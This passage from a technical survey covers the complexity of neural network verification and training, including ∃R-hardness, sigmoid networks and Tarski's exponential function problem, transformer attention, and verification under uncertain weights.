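Two gated neurons can therefore multiply exactly. For a = 2 and b = 1, they contribute about 1.462 and 0.538, which add up to the product, 2. Wurm's theorem isn't stated for gated units, but the same reduction shows that reachability is ∃R-hard for networks that use SwiGLU. It doesn't show that the problem is in ∃R, because the exponentials may not cancel in other networks. If the gate is a plain sigmoid, the corresponding sum is a, so this construction doesn't multiply.

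Attention lets transformers combine information from different tokens. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes an attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax. The first multiplication compares tokens and gives each pair a score. The softmax uses exponentials to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the second multiplication uses these weights to average the tokens' values.

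Verifiers usually replace these products with linear bounds, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) did. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, xy is at least x + y − 1 and at most x. At x = y = ½, these bounds are 0 and ½, while the true product is ¼, so such a verifier is sound but incomplete.

Alexandr and colleagues study attention without the softmax, called lightning self-attention, whose outputs are polynomials of degree 3. With four input numbers, its boundaries had Euclidean distance degrees between 7 and 39, compared with 45 for a typical polynomial of degree 3. Verification is still ∃R-complete in the worst case if the layer can have several attention heads, which are copies with different weights. If the input is a single token x with one coordinate fixed at 1, each head can output any chosen quadratic expression xᵀAx, so several heads together can encode any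 system of quadratic equations. This argument fails with a softmax, because a single token always gets the weight 1 and xᵀAx no longer appears in the output.

Published complexity results for transformers mostly concern a different question, whether the network accepts any word at all. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that this is undecidable for a class of transformers whose attention selects only the highest-scoring positions, if words can have any length. The problem is NP-complete if the input includes a length limit written in unary, which makes the input at least as long as the words. An accepted word is then a short certificate, because it consists of letters rather than real numbers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that verification of another kind of hard-attention transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require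 exponential memory.

The difficulty in these results comes from long words. The results don't determine the complexity when the number of tokens is fixed and their embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that represent them, may vary within a small range. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* studies this setting, where attention multiplies real unknowns.

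## Can networks with sigmoid or tanh activations be verified exactly at all?

Nobody knows. For ReLU and polynomial activations, exact verifiers exist, although they may take exponential time. For sigmoid and tanh, one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function, is true. If the conjecture is false, the problem may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always stops with the right answer.

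The function tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) has the same S shape as the sigmoid σ but takes values between −1 and 1. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a tanh neuron is a rescaled sigmoid neuron, and results about one carry over to the other.

### Why polynomial constraints are not enough

The proofs that reachability is in ∃R describe each neuron with polynomial equations. No polynomial equation describes the exponential function. If a nonzero polynomial P satisfied P(x, e^x) = 0 for every x, the terms with the highest power of e^x would have to cancel against the other terms, but they outgrow the others for large x. Adding auxiliary variables doesn't help, because Tarski's quantifier elimination would remove them.

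Counterexamples also become harder to write down. The only input with σ(x) = 1/3 is x = −ln 2. Unlike √2, this number is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. Choosing a simple input such as x = 1 doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the output, σ(1) = e/(e + 1), is then transcendental.

Even checking a proposed counterexample can be difficult. A computer can calculate a network's output to as many digits as we like, and if the output differs from the threshold in the specification, enough digits will show which is larger. But if the two are equal, no number of digits alone will prove it. With polynomials, there is a computable limit on how close two different values can be, so the computer can stop at that precision and conclude that the values are equal. No such limit is known for nested exponentials, which deep sigmoid networks produce.

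### Tarski's exponential function problem

After finding his algorithm for deciding whether sentences about real numbers with addition and multiplication are true, Tarski asked whether there is also one for sentences that contain e^x, such as "there is an x with x·e^x = 1". This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

A common way to prove a theory undecidable is to show that the integers can be defined in it. The theory of the reals with sine is undecidable for this reason, since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer. The exponential function doesn't allow such a definition. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) explain in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* that, as a consequence of a 1996 theorem of Alex Wilkie, every set of real numbers defined with exponentials is a finite union of intervals and single points, which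 the set of integers is not.

In the same year, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns numbers z₁, …, zₙ of which none is a combination of the others with rational coefficients (for n = 1, z₁ must not be zero). It states that at least n of the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ)

are algebraically independent, so no nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients is zero at those n numbers. Taking z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e gives the numbers 1, e, e and e^e, so e and e^e would have to be algebraically independent. Whether e^e is even irrational is a long-standing open problem.

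Roughly speaking, the conjecture implies that two expressions with exponentials can be equal only for an algebraic reason. An algorithm can search for that reason while computing more digits to look for a difference, and one of the two searches must succeed. Macintyre and Wilkie also found that a positive answer is equivalent to a weaker statement, that an algorithm can compute how close to zero an expression can get, without being zero, at a well-behaved solution of a system of exponential equations. The algorithm could then use this distance to decide when to stop computing digits, which it otherwise has no rule for.

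In 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro proved, assuming Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers, that every true sentence about the reals with e^x follows from a simple set of axioms. These are the usual rules of arithmetic and order, e⁰ = 1, the fact that e^x is its own derivative, and the principle that every nonempty definable set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. A program can therefore search through all proofs from these axioms until it finds one that proves or refutes a given sentence. Its answers are correct even if Schanuel's conjecture is false, because the axioms are true of the real numbers. The conjecture guarantees only that the program always stops, and gives no limit on its running time.

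Schanuel's conjecture was still open as of November 2026. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) assumes it to prove a statement about the common zeros of exponential expressions.

### From networks to formulas and back

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a verification problem. Their networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation,

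NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

An algorithm can verify all such networks exactly if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

Translating a network into a formula is the easy direction. Every sigmoid neuron y = σ(z) becomes the equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z. For example, the question whether 4σ(x) can reach 3 for x between 0 and 1 becomes

∃x ∃y: 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and (e^x + 1)·y = e^x and 4y ≥ 3.

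The answer is no, because it would require e^x ≥ 3 and therefore x ≥ 1.0986.

In the other direction, neurons have to express products and exponentials. Logarithms are enough for both, because y = e^x means x = ln y, and ln(u·v) = ln u + ln v for positive numbers. (Isac and colleagues treat negative numbers and zero as separate cases.) To get logarithms, they use the fact that a verifier searches for inputs, which makes it possible to run a neuron backwards. If a is an input and the specification requires σ(a) = x, the verifier has to find the a that produces x. For x between 0 and 1, this gives

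σ(a) = x, so a = ln x − ln(1 − x),

tanh(b) = x, so 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x),

c = NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

Adding these up gives a − 2b + c = ln x. NLReLU cancels the ln(1 + x) term. It also gives ln x directly for x > 1, as NLReLU(x − 1).

Now take the sentence "there is an x with x·e^x = 1". A solution has to be positive, so we can take logarithms and get ln x + x = 0, which also forces x to be below 1. The network gets the inputs x, a and b, and the specification requires

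σ(a) = x, tanh(b) = x and a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = −x.

The verifier should answer yes, with x ≈ 0.567, a ≈ 0.270 and b ≈ 0.643.

This only handles sentences that begin with "there exist", whereas Tarski asked about all sentences. By Wilkie's theorem, every sentence with e^x has an equivalent that begins with "there exist", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general method for finding it. They therefore used another result by Macintyre and Wilkie, which shows that it is enough to decide sentences in which exponentials appear only as e^(1/(1 + x²)). There is a known method for finding the equivalents of those sentences.

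### Is the sigmoid enough on its own?

Isac and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds without NLReLU, which few networks use. Tanh can't replace NLReLU, because a tanh neuron is a rescaled sigmoid neuron.

It was also unclear whether verifying sigmoid networks is at least as hard as solving polynomial systems. Schaefer and colleagues write that reachability is ∃R-hard for many common non-linear activations. Wurm's proof covers the exponential function, and Isac and colleagues mention similar results for the Gaussian and arctan, but none for the sigmoid or tanh. Multiplication is immediate with exponential neurons, because e^a·e^b = e^(a+b).

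Sigmoid neurons can multiply too, if we look at odds instead of values. If p = σ(a), then the odds p/(1 − p) are equal to e^a, so adding a constant to a multiplies the odds by a constant. Give the network another input b and require σ(b) = 9/10, which makes e^b equal to 9. If r = σ(a + b), the odds of r are nine times those of p, which means that

r = 9p/(1 + 8p).

Setting p = (3x − 1)/8 and r = (9 − 3y)/8 simplifies the equation to x·y = 1. For example, if x = 2, then p = 5/8, and its odds are 5/3. The odds of r are nine times that, or 15, so r = 15/16 and y = 1/2. The construction works for every x between ½ and 2, the range ETR-INV requires, and linear constraints express the additions. Reachability for sigmoid and tanh networks is therefore ∃R-hard, not just NP-hard.

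The same trick also makes NLReLU unnecessary. Replacing 9 with a larger number gives reciprocals over a wider range, and reciprocals give products, as they did for ETR-INV. These products cover only a limited range, but fractions n/d with n and d in that range can represent all real numbers. For the exponentials, y = e^w satisfies

y·(1 − σ(w)) = σ(w).

The numbers again stay in a limited range if w lies between 0 and 1. Values of w in that interval are enough because the exponent in e^(1/(1 + x²)) is always between 0 and 1. The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds even for networks that contain only sigmoid and identity neurons.

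Proving that reachability for these networks is in ∃R would thus solve Tarski's problem, while proving that it is undecidable would refute Schanuel's conjecture.

These reductions again use specifications with many equations, but adding ReLU neurons makes them work for robustness too. Isac and colleagues combine conditions using the fact that −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is at least zero exactly when both u and v are. A network with a layer of sigmoid neurons followed by a layer of ReLU neurons can therefore check a whole ETR-INV instance and give the rival class a tied score only when every constraint holds. All the inputs a and b needed for this lie between −3 and 3, so robustness around the input 0 with ε = 3 is ∀R-hard for such networks.

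### One hidden layer

The 2018 paper *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues), which introduced a tool for verifying systems controlled by neural networks, proved that Schanuel's conjecture would make reachability decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth. For one hidden layer, it gave a proof that does not need the conjecture. The idea is to replace each input x with z = e^(−x). Then σ(x) = 1/(1 + z) and σ(2x) = 1/(1 + z²), so the question whether σ(2x) − σ(x) can reach 0.2 becomes

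∃z > 0: 1/(1 + z²) − 1/(1 + z) ≥ 0.2.

Multiplying out the denominators leaves a polynomial inequality, which Tarski's method can decide. (The answer is no, because the difference never exceeds about 0.15.)

But a bias of 1 introduces the constant e, and a limit such as x ≤ 1 becomes z ≥ 1/e. Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume that e^β is rational for every bias β, and make a similar assumption about the input limits. This is a severe restriction for an exact verifier, because e^β is transcendental for every nonzero rational β, so 0 is the only rational bias the theorem allows. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because a small change to the network can satisfy it.

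A different argument removes the restriction. Finitely many fractions have a common denominator D, so all the constants are powers of a single number, t = e^(1/D). Quantifier elimination then reduces the question to whether certain polynomials with integer coefficients are positive, negative or zero at t. Since t is transcendental, only the zero polynomial is zero at t. We can find the sign of any other polynomial by computing its value at t to enough digits. Reachability is therefore decidable for all networks with rational weights and biases and one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. If the biases are zero and the inputs are unrestricted, no such constants appear and the problem is ∃R-complete.

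The argument fails if the hidden layer also contains identity neurons. Such a network can encode the question of whether some x satisfies σ(x) = x. Here x appears both inside and outside the exponential, so replacing x with z no longer gives a polynomial. The reduction from Tarski's problem needs only one hidden layer of sigmoid and identity neurons.

### Only borderline cases are in doubt

Suppose we want to check whether N(x) ≤ t for every x in a box, where N is a sigmoid network of any depth. If some input gives an output above t, so does some nearby input with rational coordinates, and a program will eventually find one by trying all rational inputs and computing their outputs to more and more digits. If the largest output is below t, interval arithmetic will prove the bound once the program has cut the box into small enough pieces. By alternating between the two methods, the program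 gives the right answer unless the largest output is exactly t.

In that case it runs forever. For example, N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) is 1 for every x, so N(x) ≤ 1 is true, but neither search can confirm it. One line of algebra proves the bound here, but no known method settles every such case. Allowing a tolerance removes these cases, and the problem then becomes NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks*.

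Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the first search in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*. Their result covers a broad class of functions that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy, including e^x and sine. If a sentence of the form "there exist x₁, …, xₙ" uses such functions but contains only strict inequalities, a program can confirm it whenever it is true. Allowing equations as well doesn't make the sentences harder to decide if they use only polynomials. Hankala and colleagues note that asking whether equations make sentences with exponentials harder to decide is another form of Tarski's problem.

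### Training with an arbitrary activation

Hankala and colleagues' main theorem is about training, the problem of deciding whether a given network has weights and biases for which the error on given data is below some threshold. They prove that for any activation function f, used alongside identity neurons, this problem is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals with f added. For the sigmoid, adding f amounts to adding e^x, so training is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. With sine as the activation function, training is undecidable.

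The theorem holds for every f because training already multiplies unknown weights by unknown values. Verification has no such products, which is why the argument for the sigmoid had to use odds.

### Softmax and transformers

Softmax turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials. With two scores, the first weight is σ(s₁ − s₂), so the sigmoid is a special case of softmax.

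A robustness verifier can ignore a softmax at the end of a classifier, because softmax doesn't change which class has the highest score. But a specification might require a probability of at least 90%. With two classes, this means s₁ − s₂ ≥ ln 9, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores before softmax. If the rest of the network uses ReLU and the inputs lie in a box with rational limits, the smallest value of s₁ − s₂ is rational. It can't equal ln 9, which is irrational, so computing ln 9 to enough digits always settles whether the specification holds.

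The softmax inside an attention layer can't be ignored. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a fixed coordinate that marks its position, and the first also contains an unknown vector x. For any linear function L, an attention head can give the first token a score of L(x) and the second a score of 0. If the tokens' values are 1 and 0, the head outputs σ(L(x)). Transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which takes the place of identity neurons. Verifying transformers with just two tokens is therefore at least as hard as Tarski's problem. This construction leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

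Conversely, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make transformers with any fixed number of tokens exactly verifiable if their other layers use ReLU or SwiGLU. Each attention weight y satisfies

y·(e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)) = e^(sᵢ),

and layer normalisation needs only arithmetic and square roots. The undecidability result of Sälzer and colleagues does not conflict with this, because it depends on inputs of unlimited length.

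Even a positive answer might not cover transformers that use GELU, another common activation. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and no formula made of polynomials and exponentials gives this probability. Some programs approximate GELU with a formula based on tanh, and a positive answer would cover networks that use this approximation.

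## Why is training a network ∃R-complete, and what does that say about verifying one?

Training a network means choosing its weights and biases so that its outputs fit given data. To state this as a decision problem, we fix an architecture (the neurons, their connections and their activation functions), data points (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m) and a threshold γ. The question is

∃θ: c(N_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + c(N_θ(x_m), y_m) ≤ γ.

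Here θ lists the weights and biases, y₁ is the label, or desired output, for the input x₁, and c measures the error on one data point, for example as a squared distance. The error is zero only if the output equals the label, so γ = 0 requires an exact fit. The ∃R-hardness proofs below all use this case.

Training a network means finding weights for given data. This is ∃R-complete because weights in successive layers multiply each other even if every neuron is linear. In verification, the weights are given and the input is unknown.

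Training is in ∃R for ReLU and polynomial activations because a real RAM can take the weights as a witness, run the network on every data point and add up the errors. This argument does not cover the sigmoid, and Hankala and colleagues linked training with that activation to Tarski's problem.

### Products of weights

In 1992 Zhang sketched a proof that training is NP_ℝ-complete for networks with identity neurons and real-valued data. In the version Schaefer and colleagues list, the instance also fixes some weights. Restricting the data to bit strings turns the NP_ℝ-completeness result into an ∃R-completeness result.

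Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, gave a full proof without fixed weights. They start from ETR-INV, whose constraints are x + y = z and x·y = 1. Their gadget for the second kind is a network with three inputs, two hidden identity neurons and one output:

N(p, q, r) = u·p + w·(v·q − r).

The unknown weights are u, v and w. Two data points are enough to make u and v reciprocals:

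N(0, 1, 0) = 1 gives w·v = 1,

N(1, 0, 1) = 0 gives u = w.

Additions are simpler to encode. If the first-layer weights x, y and −z all lead to the same output, a data point with the label 0 that sets their three inputs to 1 forces x + y − z = 0.

The gadget needs some weights to be exactly 1 or −1. Data alone can't guarantee this, because doubling all the weights into a hidden identity neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore give each hidden neuron an extra input and a connection to an extra output, and add a data point that forces the product of these two weights to be 1. Since neither weight is zero, we can rescale the neuron to make the first weight 1, which makes the second 1 too. Once these weights are fixed, further data points can set other weights to 1 or −1. The finished instances have one hidden layer, three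 outputs and data consisting only of zeros and ones.

The proof depends on leaving out connections, and a missing connection is in effect a weight fixed at zero. In a fully connected linear network with r hidden neurons, the weights form two matrices, and the network computes

N(x) = A₂A₁x + b.

The product A₂A₁ can be any matrix of rank at most r, so there is no need to solve for the individual weights. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, point out that reduced-rank regression, a standard statistical method, efficiently finds the matrix with the smallest squared error. The same method works with more hidden layers, where the narrowest one sets the maximum rank.

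Abrahamsen and colleagues conjectured that training stays ∃R-complete for fully connected networks with one hidden layer and either identity or ReLU activations. The conjecture was correct for ReLU, but if it held for the identity, every problem in ∃R would be solvable in polynomial time.

### Two outputs that share neurons

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the ReLU case for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. Many different choices of weights give the same function, so the proof encodes values in the shape of the function's graph instead of in individual weights. Each hidden neuron can bend the graph along one straight line in the input plane. If the network has just enough neurons to make the bends the data require, the data determine almost the whole graph.

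In cross-section, the output that encodes a variable X rises from 0 to 6 with slope s, stays flat at 6, then falls back to 0. This shape takes four neurons. The data fix the point where the rising side reaches height 3 but leave the slope free between 3/2 and 3. The slope represents the value X = s − 1, which lies between ½ and 2, as ETR-INV requires.

In the plane, each hill is a long ridge, and ridges that run in different directions cross. Where they cross, the network adds their heights. One unit uphill from the point of height 3, a ridge contributes 3 + s, and one unit downhill it contributes 3 − s. Suppose a data point with label 10 lies uphill on the ridges for X and Y and downhill on the ridge for Z. An exact fit then requires

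(3 + s_X) + (3 + s_Y) + (3 − s_Z) = 10,

which simplifies to X + Y = Z.

For reciprocals, the proof uses both outputs. The first output has height 3 at position 4 and slope s, so it reaches the top at 4 + 3/s. The second has height 3 at position 7 and slope t, so it starts to rise at 7 − 3/t. Bertschinger and colleagues allow only five neurons for both hills together. One neuron must therefore produce the bend where the first output stops rising and also the bend where the second starts. A neuron bends both outputs along the same line, so

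4 + 3/s = 7 − 3/t, or 1/s + 1/t = 1.

This is the same as (s − 1)(t − 1) = 1, so the two stored values are reciprocals. For X = 2 and Y = ½, the slopes are 3 and 3/2, and both bends are at position 5. With a sixth neuron, the bends could move apart and the relation would no longer have to hold.

Training is still ∃R-hard with at most ten data points per hidden neuron and only 13 different labels. In the instances that show this, if an exact fit exists, there is one whose output moves at most 25 times as far as its input. With only two labels, the problem would be in NP, because two labels lie on a line and a single output is enough to describe them. It is an open question whether any number of labels from 3 to 12 is enough for ∃R-hardness.

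### Why one output is easier

With one output, training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is in NP. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, use the fact that a positive factor can move inside a ReLU:

v·ReLU(w·x + b) = ReLU(v·w·x + v·b) for v > 0.

We can therefore assume that every weight leading to the output is 1 or −1. In the earlier example, setting v = 1 reduces v·w = 6 to the linear condition w = 6.

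A certificate lists these signs and an activation pattern for every data point. Once they are fixed, the outputs on the data are linear in the remaining unknowns, so finding an exact fit is a linear program and minimising the squared error is a convex program. Trying all the certificates takes about 2^w·D^(nw) steps for w hidden neurons, n inputs and D data points, up to a polynomial factor. For three neurons, two inputs and 100 data points, this is 8·10¹².

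Brand and colleagues found a gap in the running-time proof. The proof uses the claim that a flat boundary can divide D points in at most 2·(D choose n) ways. For D = n this gives 2, but a flat boundary can divide n points in general position in 2ⁿ ways. Brand and colleagues also give a correct method for listing the divisions. The gap doesn't affect membership in NP, because the certificate contains the right division. The problem is also NP-hard, even with two inputs, so it is NP-complete.

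The argument fails with a second output because each hidden neuron then has two outgoing weights, v₁ and v₂. Rescaling can make one of them 1 or −1, but their ratio remains unknown and multiplies the unknown first-layer weights. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) also identifies the number of outputs as the main difference between the two results.

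### Data that force irrational weights

Rational data can force irrational weights. The constraints

x·y = 1 and y + y = x

imply x² = 2, so the only solution between ½ and 2 is x = √2 and y = √2/2. Bertschinger and colleagues' gadgets turn these constraints into data points with rational coordinates. A network of the prescribed size can fit them exactly, but one of its slopes must be √2 + 1. Each slope is a product of two weights, so at least one weight is irrational.

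They prove that for every algebraic number α (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), some training instance has an exact fit with weights built from α and fractions by ordinary arithmetic, but has none in any number system that is closed under the same arithmetic and lacks α. If α is irrational, a program that computes with decimals can approximate these weights but never represent them all exactly, however many digits it uses. If a network with one output has an exact fit, it has one with rational weights, because the final linear program has a rational solution whenever it has any.

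### Restricted weights

If the instance gives a finite list of allowed values for each weight, a solution is a short certificate for networks with one hidden layer, provided the activation and error functions can be computed quickly. Doron-Arad (2024) notes in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* that this puts training in NP. Restricting the weights also makes some otherwise trivial instances hard. Suppose a network of identity neurons must output t for the input 1, with outgoing weights of 1 and biases of 0. If the first-layer weights are unrestricted, setting one to t and the rest to 0 solves the problem. If the ith first-layer weight must be 0 or aᵢ, training means finding some of the numbers aᵢ that add up to t, which is the NP-complete subset sum problem.

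For deep networks, even checking a solution can be hard. Doron-Arad shows that training with weights from {0, 1, −1} is probably not in NP if neurons can multiply and divide, because repeated squaring again produces enormous numbers. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP and relies on a conjecture about polynomials. An earlier proof that PosSLP is NP-hard used the same kind of conjecture, and *Oracle Separations for RPH* presents evidence that the earlier proof's assumptions are too strong.

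In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) allow any fraction with at most polynomially many digits as a weight. Training is then NP-complete at every depth for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, because the numbers inside the network stay short. The answer to the √2 example is "no" in this version, so limiting the digits can change the answer as well as the complexity.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the restricted problem is #P-hard for deep networks that use a non-linear polynomial activation and the identity, so a fast solver could count the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. If the problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Their proof uses an unusual error function that depends on a single binary digit of a huge output, and their result for a standard error function is weaker.

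With step activation functions, training avoids products of unknowns. Every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1, so a certificate can list these outputs for each data point. Every unknown weight is then multiplied by a known number, so training is in NP.

### Architectures that are easy to train

Brand and colleagues describe ReLU networks that can be trained optimally in polynomial time. The number of neurons must be fixed, and each hidden neuron may have only one outgoing connection, but the network can have several outputs and hidden layers. The outgoing weights can again be 1 or −1. For n inputs and w other neurons, the running time is D^O(n·w·2^w), up to a factor that depends on the length of the data.

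This condition rules out the shared neurons that Bertschinger and colleagues need. We can make any ReLU network meet it by replacing each hidden neuron that has several outgoing connections with copies that have one each. The larger network can compute everything the original can, and for a fixed original size it is trainable in polynomial time. But training it doesn't solve the original training problem, because it can fit data that the original can't. In the reciprocal gadget, each output would get its own neurons, so the two slopes could vary independently.

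According to Brand and colleagues, it is wide open whether ReLU networks of any fixed size can be trained in polynomial time. For exact fits, the general algorithms for ETR show that they can. Fitting a network with k unknown weights and biases can be written as an ETR sentence with k variables, in which the number of polynomials grows in proportion to the number of data points. Renegar's bound for m polynomials of degree at most d, (md)^O(k), is polynomial when k is fixed. The exponent makes these algorithms useless in practice. The result is compatible with ∃R-hardness because the number of neurons is not fixed across the hard instances.

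Brand and colleagues give a condition under which training is easy for linear networks with missing connections. Each input and each output must have its own separate, connected block of neurons, and an input's block must touch an output's block exactly when that input can influence that output. Each such input-output pair can then have its own coefficient, as in ordinary linear regression. Networks with a single input or a single output always satisfy the condition.

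### Does the result explain the use of gradient descent?

Solvers for NP-complete problems, such as SAT and integer programming, often find provably optimal solutions to large instances. People nevertheless train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃R-completeness explains this choice, because methods for NP problems shouldn't be expected to work on a harder class.

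But gradient descent doesn't solve the ∃R-complete problem either. It can stop far from the best weights, and it doesn't show whether better ones exist. It is useful because people accept an approximate fit. Abrahamsen and colleagues say they don't know whether training to within ε of the smallest error is also hard.

Bertschinger and colleagues think that the approximate problem may be in NP, but know of no proof. For a network with a single hidden layer whose weights must stay below a given size, we can prove it by rounding. Rounding each weight to polynomially many digits keeps the network's outputs on the data as close as required to the original outputs, so the rounded weights are a short certificate. In this case, ∃R-hardness is no reason to prefer gradient descent to a SAT solver.

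The explanation also fails for networks with one output. Training them is NP-complete when they have one hidden layer, yet people use gradient descent for them too. A more plausible reason is the size of the search, as in the example with three neurons. ∃R-completeness also doesn't always make NP solvers useless. Bertschinger and colleagues mention that custom heuristics, some combined with integer programming solvers, work well for the art gallery problem.

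Large networks may also avoid the hard instances. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can always fit the data exactly if it has more hidden neurons than there are data points and no input appears with two different labels. *Oracle Separations for RPH*, which shares an author with both hardness papers, attributes the success of gradient descent to redundancy in the networks, diverse data and architectures refined over decades. The hardness results concern only training error, and Bertschinger and colleagues know of no direct consequence for how well a network performs on new inputs.

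Unless NP = ∃R, no efficient algorithm can translate every instance of the question of whether an exact fit exists into an equivalent SAT problem.

### Why the hardness does not carry over to verification

Once training is finished, the weights are constants. In the reciprocal gadget with identity neurons, u = w = 2 and v = ½ give

N(p, q, r) = 2p + q − 2r,

which is linear in the inputs. Deciding whether it can reach a given region is a linear program, although finding the weights of such networks is ∃R-complete.

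The ReLU networks in Bertschinger and colleagues' proof are also easy to verify. They have two inputs and one hidden layer, so with 1,000 neurons a verifier has at most 500,501 regions to check, and this maximum grows only with the square of the number of neurons.

| Network with one hidden layer | Training it | Deciding reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Identity neurons, fully connected | polynomial time | in P |
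| Identity neurons, some connections missing | ∃R-complete | in P |
| ReLU, two inputs, one output | NP-complete | in P |
| ReLU, two inputs, two outputs | ∃R-complete | in P |
| ReLU, any number of inputs, two outputs | ∃R-complete | NP-complete |

Training cannot be efficiently translated into verifying a ReLU network unless NP = ∃R. One possible translation would build a larger network that takes the unknown weights as its inputs and computes the training error. That network would have to multiply its inputs, but ReLU neurons with fixed weights can only compute piecewise linear functions. Squaring neurons can multiply, which is why reachability is ∃R-complete for networks that use them.

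The irrational weights don't complicate verification either, because the stored network contains only rational numbers. Products of unknowns appear again only if the weights are uncertain during verification.

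## What changes when the weights are uncertain?

An exact verifier reads a network's weights from a file, but the hardware that runs the network may use different ones. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly accesses rows of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight with the 8-bit value 85, which becomes −43 when its sign bit flips. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7·10³⁷. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites a Rowhammer attack that cut accuracy by up to 99%, carried out by an attacker who knew nothing about the model. Radiation can also flip bits, which is a concern in aircraft and spacecraft. On analog chips, which compute with electric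 currents, small manufacturing variations change all the weights slightly.

When the weights are uncertain, we may know only a range for each one, and a guarantee has to hold for every combination of weights in those ranges. This differs from Soltanalian's setting, where random noise changes the weights once and the verifier then receives the changed weights.

Wurm analysed this kind of uncertainty in September 2026. The definition separates stored weights from edges, the connections between neurons, because a network may use one stored weight on several edges. Convolutional layers do this when they apply the same small filter all over an image, so a fault in one stored weight affects many edges at once. Let θ be the list of stored weights, W the set of all combinations within the given ranges, and N_θ the resulting network. The fault question is whether some of these weights, together with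 some allowed input, lead into an unsafe region:

∃θ ∈ W ∃x: In(x) and Out(N_θ(x)).

The safety question is whether all of these weights give acceptable outputs on all allowed inputs:

∀θ ∈ W ∀x: if In(x), then Good(N_θ(x)).

Wurm proves that the fault question is ∃R-complete for ReLU networks and even for networks that contain only identity neurons. With known weights, reachability for identity networks is in P. The safety question is ∀R-complete for ReLU networks. The argument for membership in these classes is the same as for known weights, with an extra unknown for each uncertain weight.

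### Building the reduction

The hardness proof starts from ETR-INV, whose constraints are sums and inversions. Take the system that forced an irrational weight in training:

a·b = 1 and b + b = a.

Its only solution between ½ and 2 is a = √2 and b = 1/√2. The network that encodes it has a single input, which the specification fixes at 1, so only the weights are uncertain.

Each variable becomes a stored weight that can range from ½ to 2. An edge with weight p_a leads from the input, which is 1, to a neuron v_a, so v_a has the value p_a. Likewise, v_b has the value p_b.

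To encode the inversion constraint a·b = 1, the network uses one more stored weight, q, on two edges. One edge leads from v_a to a neuron m, so m = q·v_a. The other leads from the input to a neuron o, so o = q. The unsafe region requires o = v_b and m = 1. The first condition makes q equal to b, so the second gives a·b = 1.

The sum needs no new weight because the unsafe region includes the constraint v_b + v_b = v_a. Edges with a weight of exactly 1 carry all these values to the output layer, where the specification can refer to them.

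| p_a | p_b and q | m = q·v_a | v_b + v_b − v_a | Unsafe region reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | no |
| 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.999698 | 0 | no |
| √2 | 1/√2 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The same steps work for any ETR-INV instance, and the weights that put the network's output in the unsafe region are exactly the instance's solutions. Every neuron in the construction has a positive value, so replacing the identity neurons with ReLU neurons doesn't change their values.

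For the safety question, Wurm combines the conditions into one output. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), a ReLU network can compute

h = |o − v_b| + |m − 1| + |v_b + v_b − v_a|.

This output is never negative, and it is zero only if all the conditions hold. The claim "h > 0 for all weights in the ranges" is therefore true exactly when the system has no solution. In the example, the weights 1.414 and 0.707 give h ≈ 0.0003, and the claim fails only at √2.

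### Do tighter tolerances help?

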